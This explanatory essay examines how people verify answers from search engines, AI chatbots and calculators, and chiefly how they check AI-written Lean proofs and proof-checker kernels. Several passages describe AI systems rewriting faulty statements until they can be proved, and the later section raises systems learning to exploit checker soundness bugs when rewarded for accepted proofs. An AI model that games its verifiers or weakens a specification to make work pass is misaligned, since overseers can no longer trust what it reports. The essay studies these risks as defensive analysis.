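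The wording of a search made a large difference to whether it returned unreliable sites. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns. None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with "engineered famine" did. Reputable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so a search for it mostly finds sites that repeat the same story. Researchers call this a data void. In about 9% of all searches about false articles, people had pasted in the headline or web address. Of these searches, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of the others.

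People misuse a search engine when they copy the headline as their query, since a better search was available. This makes them more likely to misread the results by taking several sites that repeat one another as independent confirmation.

Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. It therefore made people more willing to accept articles in general, which increased false acceptances and reduced false rejections. The fact-checkers also often disagreed. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose label did not depend on a single fact-checker, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments.

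Later work suggests that how people search matters more than whether they search. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 searches from the fifth experiment. People who correctly identified a false article had made more searches and borrowed fewer words from the headline. The researchers then asked 200 new participants to check fresh misleading articles. Most saw a search tip, such as a suggestion to use their own words. The tips did not significantly improve the quality of the search results, and 31% of participants still believed the article. Everyone in the new study could search, so it cannot show whether searching did harm.

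In a smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and rated them less credible after searching online, the opposite of what Aslett and colleagues found. Searching may work better when reliable pages about a claim are easy to find.

### Checking AI answers by search

Search results helped more in an experiment on answers from AI chatbots. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of correct, slightly wrong and very wrong answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results, and a third searched for themselves.

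Both kinds of search help lowered the ratings of wrong answers. Very wrong answers averaged 3.01 without search results and about 2.64 with them. People who searched for themselves also gave correct answers higher ratings, 4.16 compared with 3.98. Unlike the searchers in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, they got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

The questions probably account for much of the difference. Nahar and colleagues used general questions and avoided politics and obscure topics, and about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. For a new false news story, there may be no page with the correct answer. Users can't tell from the results alone whether this is the case, because sites that agree with one another look much the same whether they are right or wrong.

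Even with good results, people rated slightly wrong answers generously, at about 3.4 on average, which is closer to "completely accurate" than to "completely inaccurate". People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings, including those of wrong answers.

Many users don't check at all, even when the sources are one click away. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people asked a chatbot questions, and some of its answers came with links. Participants inspected the links for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. They trusted answers with links more than answers without them, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions. They trusted answers with real links more than those with random ones, so some people noticed the difference.

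Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose links they had inspected. They may have lost trust after looking, or they may have looked because they already had doubts.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observed similar behaviour in 12 students who used nine AI systems. The students were asked to judge whether the answers were accurate, but in every system they hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. Their satisfaction was high, which suggests they did not feel anything was missing. The sample is tiny, and the systems date from July 2025.

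### Estimates, units and second methods

A rough estimate made before calculating can expose a wrong answer. For 6,766 ÷ 12, a student might notice that 600 × 12 is 7,200, which is too much, so the answer must be below 600. That rules out 648, which an estimate of "several hundred" would not. The estimate's margin of error has to be smaller than the mistake it is meant to catch, and making such an estimate takes the number skills that helped the more suspicious students in LaCour and colleagues' study. Earlier research cited in that study found that students almost never estimate before calculating.

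Estimating also takes knowledge of the subject. A nurse who knows that a drug normally runs at a few millilitres per hour will question a rate of 68, but the pump's display doesn't provide that knowledge. No estimate could have caught Reinhart and Rogoff's wrong spreadsheet range, because the growth figure was off by only 0.3 percentage points and still looked plausible. Panko (2000) compares looking over a spreadsheet for unreasonable results to treating a cold with whiskey, a popular remedy that doesn't work. He still recommends doing it, as long as other checks follow.

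Checking units catches a different kind of mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. Suppose a patient needs 13.6 milligrams of a drug per hour, and each millilitre of solution contains 2 milligrams. Dividing milligrams per hour by milligrams per millilitre gives millilitres per hour, so the rate is 6.8 millilitres per hour. Someone who multiplies instead gets 27.2, in units that do not describe a flow of liquid. A calculator shows only the number, so the user has to keep track of the units. Checking units would not catch a misplaced decimal point, because 68 millilitres per hour also has the right units.

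A second method helps if it is unlikely to repeat the first mistake. Multiplying 648 by 12 gives 7,776, so 648 can't be the answer to 6,766 ÷ 12. But LaCour and colleagues also set this problem as a story about a student who pays $6,766 for four classes of three credit hours each and wants to know the cost per credit hour. Someone who forgets the credit hours and divides by 4 gets $1,691.50. Multiplying that by 4 gives $6,766 again, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't reveal that the credit hours were left out. The checker has to understand the question to catch that error.

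Typing data in twice can catch random slips, but it won't catch a formula that someone planned wrongly. Panko (2000) recommends it because a person is unlikely to make the same random slip both times, and a computer can easily compare the two versions.

A second reviewer brings different knowledge, which can help with planning errors. If three reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of finding an error, at least one would find it about 94% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance, that would drop to about 27%. Real reviewers may do worse if they share blind spots. Teams of professional programmers who go through code line by line find only around 80% of errors, according to the same paper.

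For a search, the second method is another source that did not get its information from the first. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality news sites often reuse one another's stories, so ten separate search results that match may all come from one article. To notice this, the reader has to trace where each site got the story or already know which publishers do their own reporting.

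## How does a person know that a machine-checked proof proves the right statement?

A proof assistant checks that a proof is valid, but a person still has to make sure the theorem is the one they wanted. The assistant will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### What a proof assistant certifies

David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). For example, if the list contains "A" and "A implies B", the next line may be "B". Checking such a list takes no insight, but writing one is laborious because ordinary proofs skip many small steps. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

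*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that AI systems have only recently become able to read an ordinary proof and write a formal one, a process called autoformalisation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, as long as the kernel has no soundness bug (a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false). Lean doesn't check the wording or reasoning of the paper that comes with the code. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the informal one, and not every user can. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) noted that mathematicians were using AI to convert their proofs to Lean, often without knowing the language well.

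### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first line names the statement, and the second reads:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false, although it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Ruling out that one case wouldn't be enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The correct version has to require a, b and c to be positive.

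Lean compiles the false statement without an error, because writing down a statement is different from proving it. But no proof of this version would compile.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to fix Buzzard's example by requiring a to be positive, but types a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement no longer covers any numbers. Logicians count such a statement as true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A user who saw only that the proof compiled could mistake it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

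Definitions can cause the same trouble. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining k as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But the Lean function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. So k is 0 in Lean, and a user can prove things about a number that doesn't exist. To notice this, a reader has to know how that function treats empty sets.

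### How much a person has to read

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated correctly in one line of Lean, using definitions already in Mathlib. Someone who knows Lean can check that line quickly, even though the proof has 13 million lines, and the check would take no longer if the proof were ten times as long. This is a serious problem for the claim that directing tools takes more and more work as solutions get longer.

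Other statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. According to Hales, Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, and Buzzard trusts it because human experts check it carefully. But a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The person checking it has to understand the definitions in that code before they can tell whether the last few lines state the conjecture.

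The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. A group is a collection of things, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined according to certain rules. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the theorem.

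The statement of Axiom's theorem takes only a few lines in a library of AI-written code called Tau Ceti, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other files. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Reading them at 50 lines an hour, which is a guess, would take 112 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

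The human work of checking a statement grows with the number of unfamiliar definitions in it, not with the length of the proof. People can also share this work, because once experts have checked the definition of a sporadic group and added it to Mathlib, nobody has to check it again for the next theorem. But a mistake in a shared definition spreads to the theorems that use it. Those theorems would still follow from the axioms, but they might not mean what their readers think. Bastounis and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the risk when they warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it.

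### When a proof is evidence for the statement

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence by far that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If the library's definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list. The statement that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and no proof of it would compile. A successful proof therefore rules out every mistake of this kind, without anyone reading the definitions.

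A machine-checked proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the definitions that make the theorem easier to prove. For example, the classification of finite simple groups states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If one of the definitions on the list is too broad, the list includes extra groups, and the theorem is still true but weaker. The theorem is also weaker if the definition of "simple" is too narrow, because the theorem then covers fewer groups. If the list accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivial.

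How much a proof should reassure a checker therefore depends on where the statement came from. In an invented example, 100 formal statements represent theorems already known to be true, but only 80 are correct and the other 20 contain a mistake. If a capable AI system can prove all the correct statements but only 2 of the faulty ones, then 80 of the 82 proved statements are correct, or about 98%. If the system may also rewrite a statement whenever it gets stuck, and ends up with proofs of 18 of the faulty ones, then only 80 of the 98 proved statements are correct. That is about 82%, hardly better than the 80% that were correct before the system tried to prove them. The example shows why it matters that someone settles the statement before the search for a proof begins.

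The argument is also weaker for open problems. An accurate statement may be false or too hard to prove, while a faulty one may be easy to prove, so an unexpectedly simple proof is a reason to reread the statement. This kind of evidence isn't available for a statement with no proof, like the Hodge conjecture entry.

A person checking a definition can get some of the same reassurance by proving known facts about it. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. If Lean verifies that the group in the library has that many, this rules out many possible mistakes, and the person only has to read one short statement.

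### What the Lean code in OpenAI's release covers

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code, but that in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves roughly 252 papers, 35% of the release, whose code at least states the main theorem.

Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this result an impressive achievement, but it isn't the conjecture. A paper in the release can therefore come with Lean code even if Lean hasn't checked its main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete.

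The 38 papers are the easiest cases to spot, because the main theorem is absent. A theorem that is present but slightly wrong takes much longer to find. Buzzard stresses that for many of the papers nobody has yet done all the necessary checks, though he has no reason to expect them to fail. The papers without code do carry a risk, since three of them have already been retracted because of a sign error.

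Counting accepted code can be even more misleading. Hales lists the ATLAS project as a milestone. Researchers at Meta used AI to formalise a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks, producing 45,000 declarations (definitions and theorems) that Lean accepted. But Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the code. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material and found that the project had succeeded on exactly the results already in Mathlib.

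These comments come from individual readers, not a survey of all 26 books. Still, they are a reason for caution about using AI to check translations, because Meta's project mostly used other AI systems to test whether its translations were faithful.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. In a statement quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said that its AI agents found the solution in about 88 hours and that the Lean formalisation and verification took another 17.

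Part of the argument that followed was about the problem itself, whose official wording allows an external force in two of its four accepted versions, as The Rundown AI explains. OpenAI relied on those versions. Howlett calls this a controversial loophole in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* A formal statement can match the official wording exactly without settling the question many people had in mind.

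Bastounis and colleagues also object that Lean did not check the paper OpenAI published in ordinary mathematical language alongside the Lean code, because an AI system can prove the right theorem in Lean without following the written proof. OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which might lead a reader to conclude that Lean had checked the paper.

A Lean proof can compile even when the written proof it was meant to formalise is wrong. In one example, researchers gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but this product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that compiled.

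This is a natural result of how autoformalisation works. The AI system writes a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, then revises it until it compiles. Nothing in this procedure rewards the system for keeping the original reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the system has to depart from it to produce a proof that compiles.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes researchers describe two mismatches in detail. The first concerns a lemma that limits the size of an equation's solution and its first m derivatives. In the paper, the limit depends on the first m + 4 derivatives of the input, but in the closest Lean theorem it depends on the first m + 5, so the Lean version is weaker.

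The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. The solution is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If the input has r derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ʳ. Solving the equation slows this decay by one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives slows it by another m. The terms therefore shrink like 1/|k|³ when r = m + 4, and like 1/|k|⁴ when r = m + 5. In two dimensions the sum is finite for any power above 2, so both arguments work. The paper's stronger claim appears to be correct on this point, although Lean hasn't checked it.

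The second mismatch is larger. Both proofs require a bound on the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The paper's bound uses one measure of the difference between two solutions, while the Lean bound also uses a second, which depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place. The Lean proof derives its bound differently, without using a theorem that the paper takes from the literature.

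Neither mismatch casts doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They make no claim about whether the paper's proof is right, but they think it needs the same peer review as any other proof. Ten days later, seven mathematicians who work with Lean wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that there seemed little doubt that the solution was correct, even though the written proof was "mostly incomprehensible". They also found that many of the written versions in OpenAI's October release differ from the formal ones in subtle or significant ways.

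The formal theorem is enough for someone who only wants to know whether blow-up is possible, even if the written proof is full of mistakes. Those mistakes matter to anyone who wants to understand why the theorem is true or use the method elsewhere. They also matter for training. Bastounis and colleagues point out that future AI systems will learn from the mathematical literature, including any wrong proofs in it. And a reward for Lean code that compiles ignores the written reasoning, as does a reward based on an answer key.

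One remedy is to have an AI system translate the finished Lean proof back into ordinary language for readers, but Bastounis and colleagues note that somebody would then have to confirm that the new translation is faithful. Finding mismatches may be easier than ruling them out. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in the two passages, it took just over three minutes to produce each list, but the researchers describe checking such cases by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

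### Can a program guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument extends the example of the number k that doesn't exist. Suppose a textbook has a numbered list of equations, each involving n and several unknowns. For each equation, the textbook defines k as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. To be faithful, a translation program has to determine whether k exists. If k exists, the program can translate the definition into Lean, and if it doesn't, the program should refuse.

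This is easy to settle for x + y = n, but the researchers prove that no program can settle it for every equation with at least nine unknowns. Their proof builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of deciding whether such equations have solutions. Even a program given the answers to the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop, could not do the task. More complicated definitions make it harder still, with no upper limit. The researchers informally describe faithful autoformalisation as "harder than any computational problem".

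The theorem applies only to a translator that must always either translate a text correctly or declare it untranslatable. It doesn't cover a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell", and the researchers accept that a trustworthy translator would sometimes have to give that answer. A translator could also ask the author to prove that k exists before using it, as a good referee does. The definitions in the theorem are also far more troublesome than those in most textbooks. For practical purposes, the mismatches in the ATLAS and Navier–Stokes code are better evidence that today's translations need checking.

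### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have relied on it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. When OpenAI produced such a proof in October 2026, five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross agreed to examine it. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version ran to 1,147 pages and that the committee planned to release the Lean version first.

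On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. The committee did not need to check each step of the formal proof, because Lean had done that.

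Douglas and colleagues wrote in their statement of 25 November that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

As a simple analogy, suppose someone announces that there is a prime number between 90 and 100 but formally proves only that there is an odd number in that range. The proof would be valid even if the number they had found was 91, which is 7 × 13. To find out whether the announcement is true, a checker has to notice that "odd" is too weak and then test whether the number is prime. If the number is 97, the announcement was correct, but the original theorem didn't show it. Noticing the gap requires knowing what the theorem was supposed to state, and few people know that for Yang–Mills theory.

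The committee also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research on which the construction rests. Lean can't check whether credit is fair, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

The expert checking was slower than the committee had hoped. On 3 November the committee expected to release the Lean proof the following week, but it did not release all of OpenAI's remaining material until 25 November. It labelled each remaining item as unassessed, listed the problems it already knew about, and said it would recruit more experts. The "unassessed" label keeps readers from mistaking publication for approval, and Marro and colleagues' third verdict, "unresolved", fits those items well.

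### The same problem in software

Programmers face this problem whenever they test a program or prove that it meets a specification. The specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers might say that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. If the programmer adds that the output must be as long as the input, a program can still return a list of zeros. If they also require every number in the input to appear in the output, a program can still turn 3, 3, 5 into 3, 5, 5. The specification must also say that each number appears equally often in both lists.

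Ordinary tests can catch some of these mistakes. Anyone who runs the sorting program on a few lists will notice if it returns nothing or only zeros, but they might miss the third fault unless one of their lists contains a repeated number. Training can favour programs that pass the tests despite such faults, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Buzzard's argument that a successful proof supports the statement gives little reassurance about a program's specification. The classification of finite simple groups was true before anyone wrote it in Lean, so a serious mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the statement unprovable. But the AI system writes the program to fit the specification, and a weaker specification is easier to fit.

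Most software also has no official statement to compare the specification with. The infusion pump that turned an entry of 100.5 into 1005 could still deliver the rate on its screen, so a specification that required it to do so would not rule out that error. To write a better specification, somebody has to think about what the nurse meant to type, and watching nurses use the pump may be more useful than reading its code.

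## How far can a person trust the program that does the checking?

A person can ask a tool the right question, read the answer correctly and still be misled because the tool has a fault. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013), in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, describe how this happened to them with Mathematica.

### A determinant with two wrong values

The three mathematicians were testing a conjecture about determinants. A determinant is a number calculated from a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. Karlin and Szegő had proved in 1961 that certain determinants are always positive, and the three mathematicians hoped to extend this to a larger class. They searched for a negative determinant, which would refute their conjecture. They used only whole numbers and exact formulas, which rules out rounding errors, and they trusted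 the results completely.

One researcher found some counterexamples with Mathematica, but a colleague checked them in Maple and found that they weren't counterexamples. They couldn't tell which program was wrong, or whether the mistake was in their own code, so they went through their algorithms again from scratch. Mathematica then produced counterexamples to Karlin and Szegő's theorem, which has been proved, and gave different answers to the same calculation, which suggested that the error was in Mathematica.

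The original calculation was too complicated to convince anyone else, so a simpler test replaced it. The test filled a 14 × 14 matrix with random whole numbers, multiplied the columns by huge powers of 10, added small random numbers and computed the determinant twice in Mathematica. In one run the answers were about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. Maple and SageMath both gave about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude.

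The second wrong answer is 2.5 times the first, to every digit the trio printed. That looks like a clue, but Mathematica's source code is secret, so outsiders couldn't follow it up. Durán and colleagues never worked out which matrices set off the fault, only that it affected versions 8 to 9.0.1 and apparently not versions 6 and 7. They reported it to the manufacturer, Wolfram Research, in October 2013, and the company agreed that there seemed to be a serious mistake. *Beyond the Black Box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) quotes the trio's later complaint that nothing had changed by June 2014.

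### Repairing a fault in open code

SageMath, whose code is open to anyone, has also had a determinant fault. In January 2013 a user reported that version 5.6 never finished calculating the determinants of some large matrices. Switching to another of SageMath's algorithms avoided the problem, which showed developers where to look. Demeyer then found that the calculation stalled only for matrices with 51 to 63 rows. A recent change elsewhere in the matrix code had caused two parts of the program to keep calling each other for those sizes. Another developer approved his repair two days after the report, and the next version of SageMath included it less than a month later.

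The comparison is a little unfair to Mathematica, since a calculation that never finishes is much easier to notice than a wrong number. Demeyer and colleagues also accept that open software contains errors. But Demeyer could read the code, so he could find the cause himself instead of waiting for a company to do it.

He also added automatic tests for future versions. One uses the rule that the determinant of A² (the matrix A multiplied by itself) is the square of the determinant of A. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has determinant 2×2 − 1×1 = 3. Its square has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and determinant 25 − 16 = 9, which is 3². This test needs no second program and no known answer. However, it can't detect a program that drops minus signs, because 3 and −3 have the same square, and Durán and colleagues needed only the sign.

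Researchers can also compare commercial programs with a trusted collection of formulas. For *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022), Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues built a translator that converts formulas from a US government reference work into Maple and Mathematica. An earlier version of the translator had exposed a sign error in the reference work. When a formula fails such a test, the fault may be in the reference work, the algebra program or the translation, which the researchers consider the most critical part.

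Comparing the results of different programs doesn't help if the fault is in something they share. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain numbers wrongly. Two different programs that used the chip's division could have given the same wrong answer.

### Why proof assistants have a small kernel

Durán and colleagues had to trust every part of Mathematica that their calculation used. In a proof assistant, the trusted part is much smaller because the program that finds a proof is separate from the program that checks it.

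In Lean, a person or an AI system writes a proof that leaves out many details. A large program, the elaborator, fills them in and produces a complete record of the proof, which the kernel then checks step by step. Suppose a step applies the rule "if n is even, then n² is even" to the number 6. The record has to include a proof that 6 is even. If a bug makes the elaborator insert a proof that 8 is even instead, the kernel rejects the step because the proof is about the wrong number.

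A fault in the elaborator can therefore waste time but can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. The kernel, however, is more complicated than the multiplication that confirms a pair of factors, and a single fault in it can let through a purported proof of any statement, even a false one.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

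On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong.

The official kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but the version used was a week old and lacked an unrelated check. The false proof exploited both faults. The developers had already fixed the fault in Nanoda, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

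On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same fault could also have "proved" the Collatz conjecture. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report, three days after the disproof became public. In that day's release notes, Lean (2026), they told users who deal with possibly dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well.

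De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. A claim to have refuted a famous conjecture attracts close attention, so a false proof of something experts already expected to be true might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### When two checkers fail together

A second checker is useful because it may catch what the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 faulty proofs. If their failures are independent, both accept the same faulty proof only once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If one shared fault causes all their failures, they accept the same faulty proofs, and the combined rate is still 1 in 1,000. If the second checker accepts a tenth of the faulty proofs that get past the first, both accept 1 in 10,000 faulty proofs, a hundred times the rate for independent checkers.

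Some Lean checkers share faults. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmer had copied the relevant part of the design. Writing a checker independently reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since people working independently can still make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested how often this happens. They gave students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides whether radar signals come from a threatening object. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested much more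 heavily.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, sometimes eight at once. The students had also named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five companies, using the original specification and three programming languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two studies. The table gives the number of inputs, out of a million, on which at least two programs failed.

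| Programs | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as expected, and the AI agents' programs between 7 and 71 times as often. Changing the programming language had almost no effect on the observed number of joint failures, which suggests that the agents misunderstood the same parts of the problem. Joint failures were still rare, at about 0.04% of inputs for the AI programs, so extra versions can be worth having. But their value depends on how independently they fail, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also starts from this point.

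All the programs in both studies followed one specification, and a mistake or ambiguity in it could have affected every version. Lean's checkers likewise all implement the same logic, so a contradiction in it would get past all of them.

The Collatz disproof exploited two unrelated faults, one in the official kernel and one in nanoda. The one-in-a-million figure applies only to a faulty proof that someone submits without regard to the checkers' weaknesses. If someone keeps trying until a proof passes, a million independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, give about a 63% probability of at least one success. A person or AI system that can study the checkers' code may need far fewer attempts.

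A system rewarded in training whenever a checker accepts its proof could in principle learn to exploit the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that some people began to worry about this as AI-written proofs became larger and more common. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### The August bug hunt

AI has also made it easier to find kernel faults before anyone misuses them. Three days before Kumar published his disproof, Lean's developers repaired another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, exploiting that bug required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways.

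After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the official kernel for other mistakes. Nanoda caught every mistake that de Moura had listed by 1 August. The Lean (2026) release notes of 10 August show that at least one of the mistakes could have affected users of comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, unless they also ran an external checker.

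Selsam then reported three more ways to prove False. The Lean (2026) release notes of 21 August describe how other checkers fared and mention faults in an outside library that Lean used for large-number arithmetic. The table includes the July bug for comparison.

| Fault in Lean | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| Missing check on one kind of definition (July) | Lean4lean had the same fault. Nanoda did not, but the older version had a different one. |
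| The kernel's answer on whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions | Nanoda rejected the false proofs. |
| The kernel didn't reject an expression that it couldn't classify properly | Nanoda accepted the false proof. Developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the fault. |
| A memory fault in the software that runs the kernel | Checkers that don't use that software were unaffected. |
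| Errors in the arithmetic library | Checkers that don't use the library catch the resulting mistakes. |

Each external checker fails at least once in the table, but their weaknesses are different. Using both would therefore give more protection than using either alone, especially if the user keeps them up to date.

The August faults are also unlikely to affect an honest proof. Lean's developers explain in the Lean (2026) release notes of 14 September that only deliberately constructed input, not ordinary Lean code, triggers the three faults Selsam discovered later. A 13-million-line proof gives a fault more opportunities to matter than a short one does, but the extra lines add little risk if ordinary code never triggers the fault. The greater danger is an author who is trying to cheat, which may take only a few lines.

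### How much should the kernel do?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the trouble began with Lean's design. He thinks Lean's kernel does too much.

Paulson's main example is the kind of definition involved in the July bug. Mathematicians often define a collection by saying how to build its members. For example, every natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such definitions, including complicated versions in which one definition uses another. In Isabelle, developers derive these definitions from a few simpler axioms outside the kernel. A mistake in a derivation may prevent a definition from working, but it can't produce a contradiction. But the derivations are very laborious to write, and Paulson compares the work to breaking rocks.

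Several of the summer's bugs support his argument, because they involved the kernel's handling of these definitions. Breitner thinks people exaggerated their doubts about the underlying theory, but he agrees that the code needs awkward bookkeeping, which makes mistakes more likely. In August he released a tool that rebuilds such definitions from a few very basic ones and proves that the results behave correctly. This is close to the approach Paulson recommends. De Moura says another developer is working on simpler kernels.

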